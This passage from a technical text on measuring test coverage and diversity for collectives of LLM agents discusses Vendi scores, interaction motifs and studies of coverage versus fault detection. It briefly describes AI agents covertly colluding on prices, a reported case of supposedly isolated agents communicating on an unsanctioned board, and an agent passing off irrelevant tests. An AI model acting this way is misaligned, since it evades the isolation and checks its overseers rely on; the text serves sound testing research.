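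Even if measured perfectly, these scores would be of little use for detecting collusion, because three sellers that have agreed on a high price behave alike, and so do three competitors that have all matched the lowest price. The scores describe the make-up of a collective. To find out how much of the collective's behavior the tests have elicited, a tester has to compare runs.

### Differences among runs

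To compare runs, the tester first represents each run in some form, such as a list of the prices in every round. The tester then applies a similarity function to each pair of runs, which gives 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Finally, the tester combines all the pairwise similarities into one number.

The average dissimilarity between runs is the obvious measure of variety, but it rises less with each new kind of behaviour. If the runs fall into equally large groups that have nothing in common, the average is 0.5 for two groups, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe this weakness and propose a score that would double from 10 to 20 when the number of groups does.

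The Vendi score borrows from ecology, where the exponential of entropy serves as an effective number of species. The tester puts the similarities in a square matrix K, with one row and one column for each of the n runs, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its independent directions, add up to 1. They can therefore take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

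Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Suppose there are four runs. Runs 1 and 2 are identical, runs 3 and 4 are identical, and the two pairs have nothing in common.

```
        run 1  run 2  run 3  run 4
run 1     1      1      0      0
run 2     1      1      0      0
run 3     0      0      1      1
run 4     0      0      1      1
```

After division by four, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, with one ½ for each pair. The entropy is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or 0.69. Its exponential, the Vendi score, is 2, so the four runs are as varied as two completely different ones. Partial similarity gives intermediate scores. For example, two runs with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼ and a Vendi score of about 1.75.

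The score also depends on how evenly the runs are spread across behaviours. If 99 identical runs show competitive prices and one shows price-fixing, the score is only 1.06, compared with 1.00 for 100 identical competitive runs. Running the competitive market another 900 times would lower it to 1.01, whereas an extra test can never lower code coverage.

This is a serious flaw for testers, who care most about rare behavior. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) addresses it with a family of scores that have an adjustable order q. The original score has order 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare items, and higher orders give more weight to common ones.

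| Order q | Score for 99 competitive runs and one with price-fixing |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.06 |
| Infinite | 1.01 |

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. A tester looking for rare failures would want a low order because it gives more weight to rare behaviour, but it would also give more weight to a run that was odd because the simulator had crashed.

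These scores apply to anything for which a tester can define similarity. *VendiRL* (2025) uses the Vendi score to measure how varied a reinforcement-learning agent's skills are. Its emphasis on different kinds of diversity also suits testing, because two runs can be alike in one respect and different in another.

### Filling an archive

An archive count uses bins instead of pairwise similarity. The tester chooses a few descriptors that can be calculated from a finished run, divides each into ranges, and counts how many combinations of ranges at least one run has produced. Friedman and Dieng trace the method to quality-diversity algorithms, which search for many good solutions that differ from one another.

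In the market, one descriptor could be the average price over the last ten rounds (below 12, 12 to 15, or above 15). Another could be how many of the sellers' private messages mention prices (none, some or most). Together they make nine bins. If 100 runs fill four of them, the archive count is four.

Bins resemble scenario cells, but a tester chooses a cell before a run and learns the run's bin only afterward. Runs from the same cell can therefore land in different bins. For example, a price descriptor could separate the collusive runs in Huang and colleagues' market from the others with the same setup. But a tester can't simply set up a run to fill an empty bin. Testers usually take a run from a filled bin, change its settings slightly and see where the new run lands.

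Unlike the Vendi score, the archive count isn't affected by how many runs share a bin. With 99 competitive runs and one with price-fixing, the count is two if the descriptors separate them. But Friedman and Dieng point out that somebody has to pick the bin size. With the ranges above, runs with average prices of 14.9 and 15.1 count as different, while runs with averages of 15.1 and 30 count as the same. Narrower ranges would separate more runs but leave more bins to fill.

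Nobody knows whether the five empty bins are reachable, so four filled bins out of nine do not necessarily mean 44 percent coverage. Sellers in this market might never reach an average above 15 without discussing prices, and the bin for those averages would then stay empty however long the testing lasted.

### The same prices in different words

The choice of representation can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose testers run the market 100 times and the sellers charge the same prices each time but phrase their messages differently. If any two transcripts have a similarity of 0.1 by some measure of shared wording, the runs will look highly varied even though the prices never changed.

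| What the testers compare | Similarity of any two runs | Vendi score for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the messages | 0.1 | 85 |
| Prices in each round | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two similarities | 0.55 | 15 |

The runs look nearly as varied as 85 completely different ones when compared by wording, but they amount to a single run when compared by price. Language models can easily phrase the same message in many ways, so a score based on wording will tend to be high for any collective of LLM agents, whatever they do. Averaging the two similarities gives a number in between, but there is no reason to think it is more accurate.

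Prices aren't a safe choice either, because they don't reveal sellers who divide up the customers but charge competitive prices. The messages might reveal the agreement, but only if the similarity function takes their meaning into account.

A language model could rate how similar two runs are in meaning, but its ratings might not work with the Vendi score. Suppose it rates runs 1 and 2 as identical, runs 2 and 3 as identical, and runs 1 and 3 as completely different. Each rating might seem reasonable on its own, but together they give the similarity matrix a negative eigenvalue. The score is then undefined, because it uses the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Friedman and Dieng avoid this by allowing only similarity functions that never produce negative eigenvalues. One such function represents each run as a list of numbers with length 1, then compares two lists by multiplying them entry by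 entry and adding up the results, but this leaves the problem of choosing the numbers.

### Diversity and faults in image classifiers

A more varied set of tests ought to find more faults, and one of the more careful attempts to check this used image classifiers. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured the variety of the test images alone, without inspecting or running the classifier. They tested six pairings of four standard image collections, including handwritten digits and house numbers, with five classifier designs.

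First, they converted each image into a list of features using VGG-16, a neural network already trained on millions of labeled images. They then compared three measures of diversity:

- Geometric diversity treats each image's features as an arrow and computes the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. Similar images have nearly parallel arrows, which make a thin box.
- Standard deviation measures how widely the features spread around their averages. Two tight clumps of images that are far apart can score higher than a set in which every image is different.
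- Normalized compression distance is based on how well a file-compression program can shrink the images' features together, since similar data compress well.

To check that these measures respond to variety, the researchers took sets of 100 images from one class, such as deer, and replaced some with images from a second class, a third, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose with every added class. Standard deviation mostly rose, with a few dips. Compression distance hardly changed and took about an hour per set, so they dropped it.

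Faults were harder to count, because a classifier may get hundreds of images wrong for the same reason. In preliminary experiments, diversity also had no significant correlation with the share of images that a classifier got wrong. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore grouped the misclassified images by their features and by the true and predicted classes, and counted each group as one fault. They found between 85 and 187 faults per pairing. As a check, they retrained two classifiers on part of a group. Average accuracy on the rest of that group rose from zero to 67 percent for one classifier and 69 percent for the other, compared with 28 and 30 percent on other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect separate causes, though not perfectly.

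In the main experiment, they drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000) and compared each set's diversity with the number of faults it revealed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a more diverse set always reveals more faults and about 0 if there is no relationship. The table gives the range of correlations over the five sizes for four of the pairings.

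| Images | Classifier | Geometric diversity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Cifar-10) | 12-layer network | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet-4 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.18 |

Geometric diversity tracked faults consistently, and better than the neuron-based coverage metrics the study also tried. By contrast, most correlations for standard deviation weren't statistically significant. Geometric diversity is still a weak guide, because a rank correlation between 0.25 and 0.39 means it accounts for only about 6 to 15 percent of the variation in how the sets rank by faults.

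Circularity is also a risk, because the same VGG-16 features define both diversity and faults. A set with more kinds of images might contain more groups of misclassified images simply because it contains more groups overall. To test this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, correctly classified or not, for two of the pairings, and counted how many groups each random set included. This count's correlation with faults ranged from −0.27 to 0.17, and none of the positive values was significant. This makes the circular explanation less likely, though both measures still use the same features.

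That check also weakens the case for archive counts. The groups of images work like bins that an algorithm has drawn, and sets that filled more of them didn't reveal more faults.

Geometric diversity falls to zero as soon as a set contains two identical items, because two parallel arrows span no volume. The four runs in the matrix above would therefore score zero, although they show two kinds of behavior. Aghababaeyan and colleagues could delete duplicate images without losing anything, but a tester of collectives who deleted duplicate runs would lose the evidence of how often each kind of behavior occurs.

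The larger difference is that an image classifier gives one answer per image, and no image affects the next. The study's measure also applies to the inputs, which for a collective would be the setups of the runs. The study's result gives some reason to vary the setups, but it doesn't show that runs with more varied trajectories will reveal more collective failures.

### Ranking without a total

Unlike some other measures in machine learning, diversity scores don't report what fraction of a reference set a sample covers. Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to work without a reference set, because a suitable one often doesn't exist. They present this as an advantage, and advise using the score alongside a separate measure of quality.

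The Vendi score is at most the number of runs, so dividing it by that number shows how much the runs repeat one another. If 50 runs score 12 and another 50 score 18, with the same representation and similarity function, the second set is more varied. But both scores would be the same whether the collective was capable of 20 kinds of behavior or 20,000. Sets of different sizes are harder to compare, since a larger set can score higher simply by having more runs.

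A higher rank doesn't always mean better testing. Suppose three test sets have ten runs each, and the testers compare prices.

| Test set | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Ten identical competitive runs | 1.0 |
| Nine identical competitive runs and one with price-fixing | 1.4 |
| Ten runs in which the sellers name random prices | close to 10 |

The score correctly ranks the set with price-fixing above the set of identical runs. But it ranks the random sellers far above both, although random sellers could never keep to an agreement. Franco-Vivo's random pedestrians caused the same problem.

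Repetition alone also doesn't raise a diversity score, but testers need it to catch failures that occur in only some runs of the same setup. If a tester repeats every setup 14 times and the repeats come out alike, the Vendi score stays the same even though the tester has much better evidence that such a failure is rare or absent. A team that chose its tests only to raise the score would therefore cut the repeats first.

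## Counting patterns of interaction among agents

Diversity scores can rank two sets of runs, but they can't show what either set has missed, because nobody can list every possible run. But testers can list small patterns of communication. Counting only who wrote to whom, messages can connect three agents in just 13 ways, and a tester can check which of these have occurred.

### Turning a log into a graph

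An interaction graph has a node for each agent and a link wherever one agent influenced another, usually with a message. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, built one for Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. They drew a link from each commenter to the agent whose comment it answered, or to the agent who wrote the post if the comment answered the post directly. They left out agents' replies to themselves and increased a link's weight with each further reply from the same agent to the same recipient. The graph had 17,417 agents and 161,320 links.

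These links point from the commenter to the author, but influence probably ran the other way, because the commenter had read what the author wrote. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how one agent's error spreads through a collective, so it needs links that follow influence. It builds them from logs of the messages the system delivered, or from logs of whose output entered each agent's context, the text its language model works from. Context logs can show that an agent saw a message that wasn't addressed to it.

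Some logs contain neither kind of record. For these, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, have a language model read the transcript and propose links, citing the passages that support each one. A program then checks the citations. From the links, they assign the collective one of four shapes: a chain of stages, a hub with workers, a group of equals, or a shared message pool that every agent can read. The method identified the shape correctly in 76 percent of 408 runs, all from a single software framework. It was correct for only 57 percent of shared pools, perhaps because reading from a pool leaves less evidence than sending a message to another agent.

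### Thirteen patterns

In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) looked for the building blocks of networks in biology and engineering by counting every pattern of three or four connected nodes. With directed links, there are 13 possible patterns for three nodes, 199 for four and 9,364 for five. One three-node pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which X links to Y and Z, and Y also links to Z. It appeared 40 times in the network of genes that regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*.

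To test whether 40 was more than chance would produce, they compared the network with 1,000 randomized versions of it. Every node kept its number of incoming and outgoing links, because a node with many links forms many patterns for that reason alone. A program can do this by repeatedly picking two links, A → B and C → D, and replacing them with A → D and C → B. The randomized networks contained about seven feed-forward loops on average, and the real count was about ten standard deviations higher.

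Milo and colleagues called a pattern a motif only if it had less than a 1 percent chance of appearing as often in a randomized network. Whether a pattern is a motif therefore depends on the network. The feed-forward loop is a motif in *E. coli*, but it appears less often than expected by chance in food webs.

This definition doesn't suit testing. Milo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would miss important patterns that aren't unusually common, and testers particularly need to see rare patterns. The comparison also fails in small collectives. If all six traders in the market write to one another, no other graph gives every trader the same number of links. Every randomized graph is identical to the real one, so the standard deviation is zero and the comparison is meaningless. A tester can still use the list of patterns without the significance test, and many people use "motif"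 in this looser sense, to mean any small pattern of links.

### Order and timing

A graph of who wrote to whom doesn't record which message came first. *Motifs in Temporal Networks* (Paranjape, Benson and Leskovec, 2016) defines a timed motif as a sequence of messages in a fixed order, all within a time window δ. One of its examples searches a log of seven messages for cases where a writes to b, then a writes to c, then c writes to a, all within ten seconds.

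```
15 s   c → a
17 s   a → c
25 s   a → b
28 s   a → c
30 s   a → c
32 s   c → a
35 s   a → c
```

The pattern occurs twice, once with the messages at 25, 28 and 32 seconds and once with those at 25, 30 and 32. Other messages may come in between. The message from c at 15 seconds doesn't count, because it came before the other two.

*Scalable Motif Counting for Large-scale Temporal Graphs* (2022) lists 36 timed patterns of three messages, four between two agents and 32 among three. Each additional message multiplies the number of patterns by six, because it could go from any of the three agents to either of the others. There are therefore 216 patterns of four messages and about ten million patterns of ten messages.

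The choice of window matters because some patterns take longer to form than others. Paranjape and colleagues subtracted the counts for a 30-minute window from those for a 60-minute window, which left the patterns that took between 30 and 60 minutes to form. They found that some exchanges on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, need at least half an hour to develop. Computing time is unlikely to be a problem for testers, since Paranjape and colleagues' fastest method for counting triangles handled a network of more than two billion messages in a couple of hours.

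### Message patterns and failures

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that the way agents communicate is related to how they fail. They classified 851 runs by the collective's overall shape and by 14 types of failure, and found a strong association between the two. In chains, agents tended to withhold information or ignore what they received. In collectives with a hub, checking results tended to go wrong. In shared pools, agents tended to drift from the specification.

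But each shape in those runs came from a different framework, with chains from ChatDev, hubs from Magentic and shared pools from MetaGPT. The failures might therefore reflect a framework's prompts or typical tasks instead of its shape. Liu and colleagues report the same tendencies in the 408 runs from a single framework, but they planted faults in most of those runs.

They also tested whether a language model diagnoses failures better when given each collective's shape and how often each type of failure had occurred with that shape in earlier data. They scored the diagnoses from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed failures and false alarms and giving each type of failure equal weight. A small model's score rose from 0.17 to 0.35 with this information. On a separate set of runs from other systems, with planted faults, it rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. One explanation is that in the first set, the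 shape indicated which framework the collective used, and so which failures were likely.

A graph can also look normal when the agents' work is wrong. In one run, a reviewer asked that a file-transfer tool handle interrupted transfers and check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. The graph looked normal because the log contained every message the job required.

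Other researchers have counted three-agent patterns to describe how LLM agents behave rather than to find failures. Hou and Ji found that nearly all connected patterns were rarer on Moltbook than in randomized networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit in 2008, when its users were people. The pattern in which one agent comments on two others, who don't reply to it or interact with each other, was much more common on Moltbook. Patterns in which two users answer each other were more common on Reddit. If other collectives behave like Moltbook, ordinary runs will rarely produce some of the 13 patterns. However, Moltbook's agents have many owners and no common task, so a collective built for one job may communicate quite differently.

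Interaction graphs and motifs have other uses. *DIG to Heal* (2026) records interactions among LLM agents to trace errors to their source. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) adapts motifs from gene networks as design patterns for agent software. The closest coverage metric is the share of legal paths covered, which Hui and colleagues measure with FLARE, but a path is the sequence of agents in a whole run rather than a motif. None of this work uses motifs to decide when testing is complete, so motif coverage for LLM agents is still a proposal.

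### From a list of patterns to a percentage

To compute motif coverage, a tester would first decide what counts as a link and which agents are interchangeable. The tester would then list all the patterns the system's rules allow, mark those that occurred in at least one run, and divide the number marked by the total number listed.

The length of the list depends on which differences are counted. The traders in the market can form 20 different groups of three. If every trader may write to every other, the possible three-agent patterns are as follows.

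| What the list distinguishes | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Who wrote to whom | 13 |
| Also whether each agent is a seller or a buyer | 86 |
| Also which seller or buyer it is | 1,080 |
| Also whether the messages in each direction were about prices, other matters or both | 81,000 |

Rules shorten the list. If buyers may not write to one another, the 86 patterns fall to 49.

Unlike the other denominators for collectives, the list with roles doesn't grow with the number of agents. A market with 30 sellers and 30 buyers still has 86 patterns, whereas each additional trader with four possible states quadruples the number of joint states. However, using the list requires another uniformity hypothesis. The tester has to assume that any three sellers linked in the same way behave alike, whichever sellers they are and whatever the rest of the market is doing. A list of three-agent patterns also has no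 separate item for a failure that takes four agents.

The tester also has to decide whether a larger pattern counts as covering the smaller ones inside it. In the earlier ten-round run, every trader writes to every other, so all 20 groups of three have links in both directions between every pair. If only exact matches count, the run covers four of the 86 patterns (5 percent), one for each mix of sellers and buyers. If a pattern also counts when extra links surround it, the same run covers all 86.

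Exact matching is the stricter rule, and it takes missing messages into account. A chain in which A writes to B and B writes to C, but A never writes to C, counts as a different item from a closed triangle. A tester can therefore see whether any run has included the case where A fails to contact C.

But exact matching needs at least 13 runs to cover all 13 seller patterns, because each run has only one group of three sellers, and that group shows only one pattern. The sellers may also never produce some of those patterns unless the testers block certain messages, and the market would then differ from the one the developers plan to release.

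### The sellers' triangle

The closed triangle, in which all three sellers write to one another, is the most important pattern for price-fixing. The harmless ten-round run contains this pattern, so the tester marks it as covered. A 100-round run in which the sellers fix prices contains the same triangle and adds nothing to the score.

Timed patterns don't solve this on their own. Suppose the three sellers write to one another in every round. Every sequence of three messages then occurs within three rounds, because the first can come from round 1, the second from round 2 and the third from round 3. All 36 timed patterns are therefore covered long before the sellers could reach an agreement.

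A better version would count each timed pattern separately at several time scales, using the subtraction that Paranjape and colleagues used. For example, the tester could ask for each pattern to form within three rounds, over four to ten rounds, and over more than ten, which makes 36 × 3 = 108 items. A ten-round run can cover at most 72 of them (67 percent), so the tester could see from the score that the runs are too short. This improves on counting declared links, which gave the same score for 10 rounds as for 100. But three Y sellers who write to one another for 100 rounds would cover all 108 items without ever fixing prices.

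Labeling the messages by topic would separate a triangle of greetings from a triangle of messages about prices, but it wouldn't distinguish sellers who agree on prices from sellers who discuss them and fail to agree. Both runs would cover the same item, so after seeing either one, testers would gain no coverage by looking for the other.

### Influence without messages

Suppose that in a different version of the market, the testers turn private messages off and the sellers learn to coordinate through their posted prices. Seller A raises its price, B and C follow, and all three keep their prices high because each has seen that a discount starts a price war. The message log contains no links between sellers, so the three form none of the 13 patterns.

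The tester could instead use context logs and draw a link whenever one seller's price appears in the text that another seller's model reads. The graph can then represent influence through prices. But if every seller sees the full price list in every round, all three will be linked in both directions after one round, whether they compete or collude.

The tester could also infer links from behavior, drawing one from A to B if B's price regularly changes just after A's. But a change in demand can move all the sellers' prices, some sooner than others, and the graph would then show influence where there was none. A more reliable method is to run the market twice with the same settings, fix A's price at a different level in each run, and compare how B responds. LLM agents act partly at random, so the tester would have to repeat both versions many times, and then do the same for the other sellers.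 This would produce a graph of actual influence, but it would take far more work than reading a log.

### Links that nobody declared

The list of possible patterns comes from the system's rules, which agents don't always follow. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

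If the agents are isolated, the rules allow no links between them, so the list of patterns is empty. If an empty set counts as fully covered, as it does in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, motif coverage would be 100 percent before the first test and would stay there no matter how many messages the agents exchanged.

A tester should therefore report, alongside the percentage, how many observed links the rules don't allow. Any such link warrants investigation, even if no run has yet ended badly. To count these links, the tester has to build the graph from anything that one agent can change and another can read, not only the channels the developers set up.

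## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

A coverage metric is a good guide to testing only if test sets that score higher also find more failures. This is hard to check, because larger test sets tend to do both. The table shows both effects in the market, where the sellers fix prices in four of the 72 combinations of settings. The testers choose the settings of each run at random, ignoring coverage.

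| Runs in the test set | Average share of the 134 triples covered | Chance of finding the price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 16% |
| 12 | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 97% | 94% |

The table doesn't show that covering triples helps find the failure, even though triple coverage seems to predict success. Every number in it would be the same if the sellers fixed prices in one run out of 18 purely by chance, whatever the settings. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare test sets of equal size and see whether 12-run sets with high coverage find the failure more often than 12-run sets with low coverage.

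### Thirty-one thousand test sets

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes used five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including a database and a charting library. Each program had between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests, they drew 1,000 random sets of each size. The sizes were 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 3,000, stopping earlier if a program had too few tests. This gave 31,000 sets in total.

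Inozemtseva and Holmes needed many known faults, so they used mutants. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a missing function call. A test set detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it. Their tool made about 148,000 mutants. Some of these behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. The researchers assumed this was true of every mutant that the developers' full test set missed, and left those out. That removed up to 35 percent of a program's mutants, probably including some real faults that the developers' tests were too weak to catch.

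They gave each test set two scores. The first was the share of all remaining mutants it detected. The second counted only mutants in code the tests had run, so it measured how carefully the set checked the code it reached. The table shows the Kendall rank correlation between each score and statement coverage, ignoring test set size. The correlation is 1 if the set with higher coverage always has the higher score, and about 0 if there is no relationship.

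| Program | All mutants | Only mutants in code that the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Comparing only sets of the same size always lowered the correlations. They were then generally moderate for all mutants (between 0.4 and 0.7) and low for mutants in code that the tests ran (below 0.4). The correlations varied greatly between programs. In Joda Time, the correlation dropped to almost zero. In Apache POI, the correlation for all mutants stayed high enough to be useful, between 0.46 and 0.85 depending on the size of the sets.

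Decision coverage and a relative of MC/DC are stricter than statement coverage, but they did no better and ranked the test sets almost identically. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software may therefore raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their evidence for this is thin, because their test sets rarely reached very high coverage and aviation engineers have to reach 100 percent. They acknowledge that some earlier studies found a benefit only at very high coverage, but argue that most developers never reach it.

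They recommend using coverage to find code that needs more testing, not as a target, and they doubt that maximizing coverage is the right goal for tools that generate tests. In 2015, Gregory Gay and colleagues examined this on seven systems by comparing test sets generated for coverage with random sets of the same size. The random sets often found as many faults or more. Coverage worked better as a supplement. Subsets of random tests chosen to achieve the coverage found up to 13.5 percent more faults than tests generated for coverage.

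One likely reason is that a generator stops as soon as it meets an obligation, so it produces the least demanding test that counts. The scenario writer for OpenAI's airline example also stops at the first message that meets the obligation, although a longer or more confusing conversation might reveal a mistake by the agents.

### The case against fixing the size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that drawing random test sets of a fixed size can give the wrong answer about whether higher coverage finds more faults. Developers write a test for a new feature or a bug they have just fixed, rather than aiming for a number of tests, and one test may run a few instructions while another runs millions. We may therefore learn little from random draws about the tests that people write.

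Fixing the size of the test set can also remove most of the effect that the researcher wants to measure, because a larger set may find more faults by covering more code. In the extreme case, where size determines coverage completely, all sets of the same size have the same coverage, so a correlation between coverage and faults found can't be calculated.

Chen and colleagues also warn that the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between a score that follows a bell curve and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a test set found a particular fault, can't exceed about 0.8. The limit falls as one outcome becomes more common, reaching 0.58 if 90 percent of the test sets find the fault.

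One of their examples is a fault in Closure, the JavaScript compiler that Inozemtseva and Holmes also studied. Of 6,068 available tests, 23 reveal it. A random set with a tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 about 91 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between finding this fault and the share of mutants detected:

| Size of each test set | Correlation |
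|---|---|
| 5% of the tests | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 15% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.12 |

The correlation between detecting mutants and detecting this fault shrinks among large sets because nearly all of them find the fault, so their outcomes hardly differ. The weaker correlation doesn't mean that detecting mutants has little to do with detecting the fault. The correlation would also shrink in the market with sets of 50 random runs, which find the price-fixing 94 percent of the time.

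This problem matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each test set on thousands of mutants instead of a single fault. The objections about realism and about removing the effect still apply fully to their study.

### Choosing tests for coverage

Chen and colleagues propose asking instead whether choosing tests for coverage beats choosing the same number at random. They used 231 real faults from Java programs and the tests that developers had written. For each fault, they went through the tests in random order, keeping a test only if it covered something the kept tests did not, and stopped when no remaining test would add coverage. They repeated this 100 times per fault, then did the same with mutants instead of code.

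On average, the sets chosen for coverage found the fault more often than random sets of the same size, and they did at least as well as equally large sets chosen for detecting mutants. But once the tests had covered all the code they could, coverage could not help choose more, even though there were still mutants left to detect. The best strategy at every step was to choose tests for coverage until it was complete and then switch to mutants.

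This contradicts Inozemtseva and Holmes less than it seems to. They asked whether coverage can be used to tell better random test sets from worse ones, and random sets of equal size may not differ much in coverage. Chen and colleagues selected tests by coverage, which produces sets that random drawing would rarely produce. Gay's results are harder to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues chose among tests that a person had written for a purpose, while Gay's team generated tests from scratch. Coverage may work better for selecting from good tests than for creating them.

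In their experiments, when they reduced a test set that had found the fault to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. Sets trimmed to keep detecting the same mutants mostly still found it. In a collective, trimming runs by coverage would remove the repeats of each setup, just as choosing runs for diversity would.

### How closely an item is tied to a failure

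A metric can help find a failure only if covering some item on its list makes the failure likely to appear. Chen and colleagues measure this with probabilistic coupling, the share of tests covering a given item that also reveal a given fault. For each fault, they take the highest value among all the items. In their data, this maximum came close to the probability that a test set with full coverage would find the fault.

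The idea is easy to apply to the market. The table assumes that the testers run each of the 72 combinations once and sellers write to one another whenever private messages are on. For each metric, the table uses the item most closely tied to the price-fixing.

| Metric | Item | Runs that cover the item | Of these, runs with price-fixing | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared links | one seller writes to another | 36 | 4 | 11% |
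| Pairs of levels | all X, 100 rounds | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Triples of levels | all X, 100 rounds, private messages | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The value for pairs fits the two nine-run sets described earlier, which both covered every pair, but only one found the failure. The value for links explains why a test set can cover all 30 links and still be unlikely to show price-fixing.

Coupling is easy to compute, because it needs only stored runs and a record of which ones failed. But testers can compute it only for known failures. It can show that a metric would have been a poor guide to past failures, and testers then have to judge whether the next failure will be similar.

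### Counting neurons

Like LLM agents, neural networks have no source code that lists their decisions, so researchers have tried to invent a replacement for code coverage. A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs a new one. Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

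High neuron coverage is easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) reports that earlier experiments came close to 100 percent with 25 random inputs. Its own experiments reached full coverage of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits with only two inputs, though not random ones, because most inputs activated all the network's neurons. The network still made many mistakes on further inputs. Tests can cover all of a collective's declared links just as quickly.

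Sekhon proposes a finer metric that checks, for two neurons in one layer and one in the next, whether each pair among the three has appeared in every on/off combination. Across three digit-recognition networks, 550 inputs reached an average of 98.5 percent neuron coverage but only 31 percent on the finer metric. That leaves more room to tell test sets apart, but Sekhon didn't compare sets of equal size with different scores, so the result doesn't show that higher-scoring sets find more mistakes.

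Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with higher coverage scores were more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to an image. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked them with images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and retrained each one on altered images from three kinds of attack, which gave them 100 networks in total. They then calculated eight coverage scores for every network on the standard test images.

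Dong and colleagues found that neuron coverage had no significant correlation with one of two measures of robustness and a weak negative correlation with the other (between −0.16 and −0.29). Adding altered images that raised coverage to the training data and retraining didn't reliably make a network more robust either. The study compared different networks on the same test images, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults.

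In the study that linked geometric diversity to faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tested whether higher coverage finds more failures. They scored the same random sets of images with seven coverage metrics and compared only sets of equal size. Six pairings of images and classifiers at five set sizes gave 30 comparisons per metric.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults |
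|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| All seven coverage metrics together | 18 of 210 |
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |

If no coverage metric were related to faults, chance would still produce about five significant positive correlations out of 210. There were 18, but no metric was consistent across classifiers and sizes. Saturation may be part of the reason. If 100 random images already activate nearly every neuron, all the sets have almost the same score, so the metric can't rank them.

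In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated images to raise neuron coverage and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and predictions skewed toward certain classes. Like Gay's experiments, this result suggests that a metric can become a worse guide once a tool optimizes for it.

### A score that falls when tests are added

Newer metrics for neural networks try to avoid the crude threshold. One, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Yuan and colleagues presented it in 2023 with strong results. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues critically reviewed it in January 2026 in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

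Kim and colleagues object that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. For a single neuron, the metric uses the variance of its outputs. If two inputs give outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger test set still includes the first two inputs.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tester runs the +10 and −10 inputs first, the score reaches 100 and the other two inputs don't change it. If the +5 and −5 inputs run first, the score reaches 25 and then rises to 62.5 with the other two. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 percent. The metric also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to tell how much testing remains.

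The Vendi score and visitation entropy can both fall when a tester adds runs, so they are safer to use for comparing test sets of equal size.

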